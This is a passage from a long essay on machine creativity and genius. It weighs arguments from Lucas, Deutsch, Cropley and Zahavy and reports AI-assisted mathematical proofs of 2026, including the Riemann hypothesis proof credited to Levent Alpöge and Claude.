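3. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But if I am F, then F′ also describes my reasoning, so I both can and cannot see that the sentence is true.
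4. The supposition must be false, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

David Chalmers considers the first step the most vulnerable, and argues that the claim to know one's own soundness by itself leads to a contradiction. If he is right, the contradiction in step 3 gives no reason to reject F. Penrose answered that mathematicians' errors are correctable and that only their "unassailable" conclusions need to be sound. McDermott found the notion of "unassailable" conclusions too vague, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

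Even a successful version of Lucas's argument would show little about genius. Lucas conceded that the question the machine cannot answer is trivial, and that machines may outdo human minds at particular kinds of thinking. A computer that could never assert its own Gödel sentence might still discover general relativity. Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might stop being predictable, begin to "have a mind of its own" and answer Gödel's question correctly, though he would then no longer count it as a machine. His argument therefore leaves open whether people could build a superintelligent system.

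### Deutsch's missing program

Penrose concluded from his argument that physics must contain processes no computer can reproduce. David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, starts from the opposite view. He argued in 1985 that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical system, so some program could do whatever a brain does when it creates a new explanation.

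But Deutsch thinks nobody knows how to write the program. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by generalising from data. To him, how a mind comes up with a good guess is an unsolved philosophical problem, and faster chips and better imitations of human conversation will not solve it.

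The possibility Deutsch defends is very weak, since a program can exist in principle and still take longer to run than the universe will last. His doubts about current AI depend on the further assumption that people must understand creativity before they can build it. But evolution produced creative brains without any understanding, and machine-learning developers often cannot explain how their trained systems work. Deutsch could reply that evolution took billions of years and, as far as we know, only once produced minds that create explanations. That would be a good reason to think blind search is unlikely to succeed soon, but it would not show that success is impossible.

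### Cropley's ceiling

In a November 2025 paper in the Journal of Creative Behavior, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, argues that language models can never rise above the boundary between amateur and professional creativity "under current design principles" (University of South Australia, 2025). He thinks expert-level creativity would need a new architecture, so his argument does not apply to machines in general.

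The argument starts from a common definition on which a creative product must be both effective and original. Cropley looks at how a model chooses its next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" fits well but is completely expected, while "red wrench" is unexpected but makes little sense. As Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains, Cropley treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness and multiplies the two to measure creativity. The ceiling follows from simple algebra. If effectiveness is p, the probability of the word, and novelty is 1 − p, then:

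creativity = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the score cannot exceed 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when p is 1/2. A word with a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 scores 0.09. Cropley compares the maximum score with data on human creativity and places it between "little-c", the everyday creativity of amateurs, and "Pro-c", that of professionals.

The algebra is correct, but it would give the same maximum for any two quantities that add up to 1. The result therefore depends on whether novelty and effectiveness add up to 1, which Dolan notes is a simplification. Information theory usually measures the surprise of an event as −log p. If novelty is −log p, using natural logarithms, the product peaks at about 0.37 instead of 0.25, and at a different probability. This measure has no upper limit, so that peak can't be placed on Cropley's scale from 0 to 1.

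A more serious problem is that a word's probability does not measure how well it works. Suppose a hundred words would complete a sentence equally well and the model gives each a probability of 0.01. Each word then gets an effectiveness of only 0.01 and a creativity score of 0.0099, even though it fits. Human writers would also score badly. Few readers would have predicted "knits" in Shakespeare's line about sleep, so a score based on their expectations would be close to zero. Cropley avoids this result by saying that humans can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, but then he must be judging the effectiveness of human work by something other than its probability. If he judged a model's work the same way, the ceiling would disappear.

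The formula also fails when it is extended from words to whole works. If a model gave every token on a 1,000-token page a probability of 0.9, the writing would be very predictable, yet the probability of that exact page would be 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. By the formula, the page would be almost perfectly novel and almost perfectly ineffective. Nearly every long text gets a score close to zero, whether it is a tax form or a great short story. A story depends on how its parts fit together, which a score for each word cannot measure. Franceschelli and Musolesi make the related point that an agent's final product can be creative even when every step towards it was ordinary.

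Cropley also cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those results are evidence about the systems tested, and they would be just as likely if those systems were mediocre for a temporary reason. According to Dolan, the theory assumes that the model either always picks the most probable word or uses simple sampling. It leaves out human editing, and the effect of further training that rewards novelty is a question for future research.

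### Search with a checker

James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, replies to Cropley in Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* that creativity is "generation plus selection against a purpose". Cropley's model covers only generation. A system that can produce many candidates and pick out the good ones may do far better than its typical output suggests.

Turing used a small puzzle to illustrate the idea of search: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try numbers in order or at random, and it needs no insight, because checking a candidate is easy. The answer is 81. The same approach works for rare ideas. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a certain good idea each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that the idea turns up at least once in 10,000 attempts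 is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

A system that fails 99.9% of the time will succeed ten times on average in 10,000 independent attempts, and it is almost certain to succeed at least once. The average quality of a model's output is therefore a poor guide to the best work it could produce.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model keeps returning to the same few ideas, 10,000 attempts are much less likely to succeed. And if the chance per attempt is one in a trillion, the probability of success in 10,000 independent attempts is only about one in 100 million. Search can make an unlikely idea nearly certain to appear only if the model gives it a reasonable chance on each attempt.

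Someone or something must also recognise the few good ideas among about 9,990 bad ones. Lean does this almost perfectly for proofs. Suppose instead that a critic, human or machine, accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the critic will accept about 9 good ideas and 100 bad ones, so only one in twelve accepted ideas is good. If good ideas are a thousand times rarer and the system makes a thousand times as many attempts, the critic still accepts about 9 good ideas but now 100,000 bad ones. A critic who correctly rejects 99% of bad ideas would be excellent by human standards but nearly useless here. Taste therefore becomes more important as search gets larger. The consultant Iliya Rybchin, another contributor to Live Science, describes creativity as connecting dots and concludes that whoever has the most dots wins, but more dots also mean many more worthless connections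 to reject.

The best-known example of a machine finding an unexpected idea through search comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played closer in that position. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire it.

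AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved by playing against itself, and learned to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During a game, it combined these abilities with a search through possible continuations. Its model of human play gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but the search found that the move was good. With p = 0.0001, Cropley's formula gives one of the most celebrated moves in Go's history a creativity score of about 0.0001.

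Move 37 is a counterexample to the idea that a system trained on human examples can only do what a human would probably have done. Humans can find such moves too. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which AlphaGo had also estimated a human would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. But AlphaGo had a great advantage over a novelist, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It could play millions of games against itself and learn from every result without anyone judging whether its play was beautiful or important. Move 37 was also legal under the existing rules, so in Boden's terms it was exploratory, even though it went against what professionals thought was good play.

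### Can an agent change the rules?

Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that language-model agents can move from exploration to transformation. They begin with the agent's tools, which developers choose in advance and which embody current ideas about the field, so an agent that uses them will presumably stay within those ideas. Recent agents can write new tools, but they consider such agents still "subject to the same human limits" because the same text predictor writes the tools.

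The argument about fixed tools is convincing for a narrow tool, such as a database of known chemical reactions, but much less so for a programming language, which most agents also have. A programming language is fixed, but anyone can use it to write any program, including one that drops an assumption everybody in the field has made. Mathematicians, too, have produced radically new theories without changing the rules of logic.

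The reply about human limits is also weaker than it seems. Humans invented non-Euclidean geometry and cubism, so a machine with the same limits could do work of that kind. The argument works only if a model of human text has tighter limits than the people who wrote the text. One reason to believe this is that transformative ideas are rare in human writing, and a predictor gives rare continuations a low probability. Some ways of generating text also discard the least likely tokens. But search can still find an unlikely idea if its probability isn't too low and a good judge is available. Training against a checker can also raise the probability of ideas that were rare in human writing.

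Franceschelli and Musolesi think the missing step is "hyperpolation", which means going outside the dimensions in which the known examples lie. A person who had only seen points on a flat sheet of paper would be hyperpolating if they thought of a point above it. Researchers can test this in simple cases by training a system on examples in one space and asking about a larger space that contains it. To run the same test in science or art, somebody would first have to design the larger space, which would itself be highly creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that we will recognise the highest form of creativity in machines only when it appears, for example as a new artistic style or a new kind of geometry.

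They identify other gaps. Agents have no interest of their own in a problem. They can store notes about past work, but the underlying model does not change, so experience does not shape them as it shapes a person. Some systems can modify themselves, but they work best where a test can show whether a change was an improvement. None of these gaps is obviously permanent, and Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that many of the constraints could disappear in the coming years.

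*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) argues that a definition of machine creativity should not depend on any particular design, because designs change. Zeng instead lists ten requirements, including identifying what is wrong with a situation, intervening, observing the consequences and then reconsidering the scope of the problem. He does not require consciousness, but he does require the machine to take part responsibly in human life, so a machine that worked out a correct new physics with no regard for people would fail his test. That requirement seems to be a condition for a creative machine we would want, more than for originality.

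The hardest part of transformation for a machine may be judging the result. A checker applies standards already set, and a transformative idea can change those standards. A cubist portrait is a bad drawing by the rules of perspective, so a system trained to satisfy those rules would learn to avoid it. AlphaGo's self-play could show that move 37 helped to win at Go, but not whether a different game would be more worth playing.

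## What do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about originality?

The proof checker Lean can verify whether a proof is correct, so AI systems that search for answers and check them should do best in mathematics. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and one they had worked on since 1859. The debate is now about whether the systems found new concepts or combined existing ones, and how much the people directing them contributed.

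### From unit distances to fluid flow

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The newsletter Understanding AI calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a plane. In certain grids, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős wrongly conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

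Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so a calculation can confirm it once it is found. As in Turing's puzzle about digits, the hard part is finding the answer, though the search here is vastly larger. Both results look exploratory in Boden's sense, since neither changed the rules of the subject.

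The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 1 September, OpenAI set its agents to work on the problem, according to *Navier-Stokes*, a Portuguese-language article. Some groups had to prove that flows stay smooth, and others had to find a blow-up. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, began with a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid. After 88 hours it had a blow-up for Navier–Stokes under a smooth outside force. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid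 ei taha mitte keegi* reports that a few mathematicians coordinated the run but did not contribute as experts, and cites an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

The origin of the central idea is less clear. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already working on the problem. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that they had proved blow-up for the Euler equations and for a simplified model called the Boussinesq approximation. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields Medalist, said he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their methods to Navier–Stokes.

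Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The Watchdog's *A.I. Is Finally Good At Math. How Excited Should We Really Be?* retells the company's account, in which the work was prompted by a jump in an internal model's performance and a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' 88 hours of work started from a human idea, and the year's most autonomous great result was less autonomous than it looks. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own 79-page paper, written with heavy use of AI, which proves that a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

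Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that the public evidence leaves out failures, and that the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help often remain secret. He cites First Proof as a more controlled test. Working mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems that used models available in late May. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. So AI could already solve a good share of ordinary research problems before the most famous results appeared.

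### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but fewer than 8% of those up to a million. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a way to estimate how many primes there are up to a given number. For one million, his method gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis limits how far off the estimate can be.

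Bernhard Riemann approached the question in 1859 through the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … = 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) × …

The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product only over primes, so the function carries information about primes. Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite total. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann suggested that these real parts are all 1/2.

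Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the distribution of the primes. A zero with real part b adds a ripple whose height near x is roughly x^b, so a zero at 0.9 would make the primes far more irregular than zeros at 0.5 do. If Riemann was right, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

|number of primes up to x − Gauss's estimate| < √x × ln x ÷ 8π

For x = 1,000,000 the limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis therefore confirms all of them at once.

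### What forecasters expected

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The model raised the known minimum share of zeros with real part 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the problem no closer to a solution. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which every zero stays at least a fixed distance from real part 1 but need not lie at 1/2. The same month, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once.

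Even so, a week before Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November, the Metaculus forecast was 2035, down from the 2040s in July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Many forecasters don't update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Only 35 days before the announcement, Tao had suggested 2050, saying the problem needed something beyond current AI. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

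A few people had expected something like this. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers should surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030, since they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took this as a joke because he had only two data points, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) considers it conservative. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had long treated a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Neither knew more number theory than Tao. An expert's feeling that machines can't do a task is evidently a poor guide to when they will, even if the expert is right about how hard the task is for people.

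### What Alpöge chose and what Claude supplied

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge's four-page note dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. A day later, the proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

Alpöge chose the approach. He knew a simpler problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me" and came up with tens of ideas that left him in awe. Hindustan Times reports that he concedes in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University,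 who compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

The only source for this account is Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. But a mathematician also has a strong incentive to claim as much credit for the Riemann hypothesis as he can, and Alpöge credits Claude with most of the final stretch of the work.

The plan of attack was old. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that a version of the hypothesis holds when whole numbers are replaced by curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. André Weil proved that if the field has q elements, the number of points on such a curve stays within a fixed multiple of √q of the expected number. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that he compared this setting, the whole numbers and a third setting from geometry to the three texts on the Rosetta stone. The whole numbers were the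 hieroglyphs, and mathematicians hoped to translate a proof into them.

In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found a much more elementary argument for one large class of curves. He constructed a nonzero polynomial that vanishes many times at each of the points he wanted to count. A nonzero polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, even when repeated zeros are counted separately. For a given degree, then, making the polynomial vanish more times at each point gives a tighter bound on the number of points. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each point, there are at most 100 points.

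Mathematicians find how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point by looking at its derivatives there. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so Stepanov's argument had no obvious translation. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are standard operations in modern number theory that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The table gives a rough translation.

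| | Stepanov's argument | Alpöge and Claude's argument |
|---|---|---|
| **What it counts** | Points on a curve over a finite field | Primes and their powers |
| **What it constructs** | A nonzero polynomial | Families of highly symmetric functions |
| **What plays the part of repeated zeros** | Vanishing many times at each point | Divisibility by high powers of primes, which grows with each theta lift |
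| **What limits it** | A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree | A more elaborate version of the fact that a nonzero whole number has size at least 1 |

The one contribution of Claude's that Alpöge singles out is the length of the chain. To count primes up to X, Claude proposed about √X lifts. A toy calculation shows why that length works. Let R be the error in the count and m the number of lifts. Each lift adds another R on one side of the final inequality, while the cost of controlling the functions grows as the square of m. Suppose, leaving out constants and smaller factors, that the inequality is:

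mR ≤ X + m²

Dividing by m gives R ≤ X/m + m. For X = 1,000,000, a chain of either 10 or 100,000 lifts allows an error of 100,010, which is useless. A chain of 1,000 lifts, which is √X, allows an error of only 2,000. The Riemann hypothesis requires an error on the scale of √X.

Anyone who had the inequality could find the best m in a minute, and Alpöge remarks that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else. Using such a long chain of theta lifts at all was the bolder idea. Alpöge writes that ideas from the simpler problem "led us" to it, so he credits neither partner alone.

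### How the community checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read, and did not publish a conventional paper. He said that Claude's account in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages and that it would be inappropriate to post it.

Checkers used two independent tools to check whether Alpöge had proved the right statement. The tools compared his theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, and found an exact match, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rely on no other unproved assumptions.

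The checker itself could still have had a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Sutherland ran the proof through several checkers. Nanoda accepted it after about 28 minutes and con-leche after just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

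The Clay Institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided what to do (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. He said it was not ready for submission. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral supervisor, thought it credible and free of major gaps. About ninety people then translated it into Lean with the help of coding agents. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that they found 293 statements that were false as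 printed and showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Many of the false statements may be slips that Masullo can fix, but proving that step is as hard as proving the hypothesis.

Masullo had avoided AI partly because he feared a model might use his ideas without credit. His approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, so his manuscript doesn't explain where their ideas came from.

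### New concepts or known ones?

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, reacted differently to the two proofs about the zeta function. He told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In Boden's terms, that is combination, done better than people had managed. At first glance, he thought the full Riemann proof had "completely different ingredients", and he found it several orders of magnitude more shocking.

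A proof can use different ingredients from another without any of them being new. In a preliminary review, Tao found that the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectured links between number theory and symmetry. After looking at an AI-led breakdown, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years. The two proofs may also be less separate than they looked to Keating. Alpöge's timeline opens with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, which thezvi calls the "Stepanov determinant" announcement, so Alpöge may have taken part of his starting point from another AI's work.

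In March, Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they are pretty sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. The proof seems to make such a connection. It combines Stepanov's way of counting points with long chains of theta lifts, which nobody is known to have done before. Whether it also contains a new type of mathematics is still open. James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

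A sceptic who equates genius with transformation can therefore still deny that the proof shows genius. But before November, the Riemann hypothesis looked like a problem that only new concepts could solve. If the proof turns out to contain none, mathematicians were wrong about what the problem required, and they may be wrong about other supposed tests of genius too. Even without new concepts, a human who had found this combination would be among the most celebrated mathematicians alive.

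Another test of a new concept is whether it is useful elsewhere. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis for families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. The extended hypothesis is closely related to the original problem, so this result is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the idea is general.

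Theoretical computer science offers a better case. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, either formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full. A shortcut taught to students finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the new theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as tables grow. The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. One settles how fast the work of multiplying two n × n tables must grow (as n to the power 2.25), and another beats the fast Fourier transform, which had gone unbeaten for sixty years as a method for breaking signals into waves.

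Several of these results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. A method that settles several old questions is more than a trick, but people had already applied the geometry of tensors to matrix multiplication for decades, so specialists still have to work out how much of the framework is new.

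### A proof that nobody could explain

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, called it ridiculous that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that this proof does not answer it at all. Conrad called it outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Almost everybody already believed the hypothesis, so they wanted to know why it was true.

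This standard is not a new hurdle that mathematicians put up once machines had cleared the old one. Tao quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians should measure success by whether their work helps people to think more clearly about mathematics. Tao breaks the work of solving a problem into five stages:

1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
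4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it.
5. The result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, and Tao expects a backlog of proofs at the other three. He calls the last stage the most valuable and thinks it is the least suited to AI. He also warns that an AI's smooth prose can make a proof harder to learn from. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. He proposes a rule that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Alpöge's proof was correct on 20 November but incomplete by that rule.

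Making the proof understandable then went faster than most people would have guessed. A team at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut it to about 300,000 lines within days, and a later version has only 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Alpöge had already admitted that his code was full of garbage. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page exposition, and then produced a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that lists the steps readers must still take on trust. The complaint that nobody can follow the proof is therefore becoming outdated, and AI is doing much of the work of making it easier to follow. An outline still falls short of the explanation that Radziwiłł wants. According to Hindustan Times, working out the proof's ingredients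 and how they fit together could take months or even years.

Stepanov's argument shows how much such work can matter. Weil had proved the finite-field version of the hypothesis almost thirty years earlier, but Stepanov found a simpler proof, and in 2026 Alpöge and Claude adapted Stepanov's proof rather than Weil's. If digestion can be this original, a machine that only supplied first proofs would lack an important part of mathematical creativity. Simplicity is also much harder to score than correctness, because Lean accepts both the 17-million-line version and the 76,000-line version.

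Tao thinks the change will alter what people admire. A month before the Riemann proof, he said in an interview called "No More Heroes" that mathematics was moving from a heroic age, in which Andrew Wiles could spend seven years in an attic working on Fermat's Last Theorem, to an industrial one. He wants mathematicians to get less prestige for being first to a proof and more for explaining it. In industrial mathematics, asking whether a theorem shows genius may make as little sense as asking which genius built a particle collider.

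### Posing problems and building theories

People, including Riemann, Erdős and Valiant, posed all the problems behind the year's famous results. The mathematician Shing-Tung Yau told a Beijing newspaper that machines are far better at solving problems than at asking questions, that the questions they do ask are not very important, and that asking takes more creativity, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that speakers at a Stanford symposium in May had broadly agreed that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter remained human work.

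*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) finds a related gap in Tao's five stages, which start from an existing claim and leave out how anyone came to make it. On this view, proof became central to mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale, not because it is the main thing mathematicians create. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures usually come from struggling with older ones. If machines settle the old conjectures in large numbers, mathematicians may lose the practice that taught them what to ask next.

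Solving and posing problems overlap, because a hard proof requires deciding which smaller questions to ask. OpenAI's agents turned to the Euler equations before Navier–Stokes, and Claude had to guess how long a chain of theta lifts needed to be before anyone could prove that the length worked. These questions were useful, and some were surprising, but each served a goal that a person had set, and the checker eventually showed whether it had helped.

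Theory-building has no such goal. When mathematicians had only positive numbers, somebody had to see that subtracting three from two was worth making possible, even though negative numbers were not the answer to an open problem. Jacob Tsimerman, who received the Fields Medal in 2026 and is going to work for Google DeepMind, suggested in his prize lecture that within a few years AI will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. If he is right, mathematicians will need some way to recognise the good ones. Lean can check that a definition makes sense but not how valuable it is, which took mathematicians decades to find out for the zeta function.

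## Can AI invent new theories of nature?

A mathematician can start from agreed axioms, but a physicist has to work out which axioms nature follows, and Lean cannot help with that. AI could therefore settle every famous conjecture in mathematics and still be unable to come up with a theory like general relativity. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models are in roughly this position.

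### Where Einstein's premises came from

Zahavy borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained them with a bag of beans:

- *Deduction:* All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- *Induction:* These beans came from the bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
- *Abduction:* All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

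Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction can also introduce a new rule, but Zahavy, like Franceschelli and Musolesi, thinks language models cannot do this. He considers them good at induction and increasingly good at deduction.

His test case is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Before then, physicists had almost no reason to doubt Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's laws predict. The excess is 43 arcseconds a century, which would take about three million years to add up to a full turn. Astronomers blamed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. A system that looked for theories by reducing its prediction errors would have found very little error to reduce, and Zahavy suspects it would also have proposed an unseen planet.

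A clash between two theories troubled Einstein. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, while James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism works through fields. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, someone in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall exactly as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

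Once somebody has the principle, deduction can do a lot with it. Suppose the box is 3 metres wide and accelerates as fast as objects fall on Earth. A beam of light crosses it in a hundred-millionth of a second, and in that time the floor rises by:

½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

To someone inside, the beam bends down by less than a third of the width of a proton. If gravity and acceleration are the same, gravity must bend light too. No one in 1907 could have inferred this from the measurements available. Astronomers first confirmed it in 1919 by observing starlight that passed close to the Sun.

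Zahavy thinks a model that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest of general relativity. It might have done so faster. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had the right kind of geometry by 1913 but dropped it because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. That mistake delayed the theory by two years. A program could look for such errors by dropping one assumption after another. But it could not deduce the equivalence principle itself, because deduction needs premises to start from.

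### Is the limit structural?

Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of finding such premises, but his evidence is a historical case rather than an experiment. Researchers have begun to test the claim more directly by withholding everything written after a discovery and seeing whether a model makes it. One of his reasons is that there was no error signal to learn from. The lack of one would stop a system that only fits curves to planetary data, but a language model also learns from arguments, including arguments about where theories conflict. Zahavy himself thinks a model could plausibly have detected the conflict that troubled Einstein, much as it detects a bug in a program. Einstein also had no more data than anyone else, so a shortage of data can't explain why a model would fail where he succeeded.

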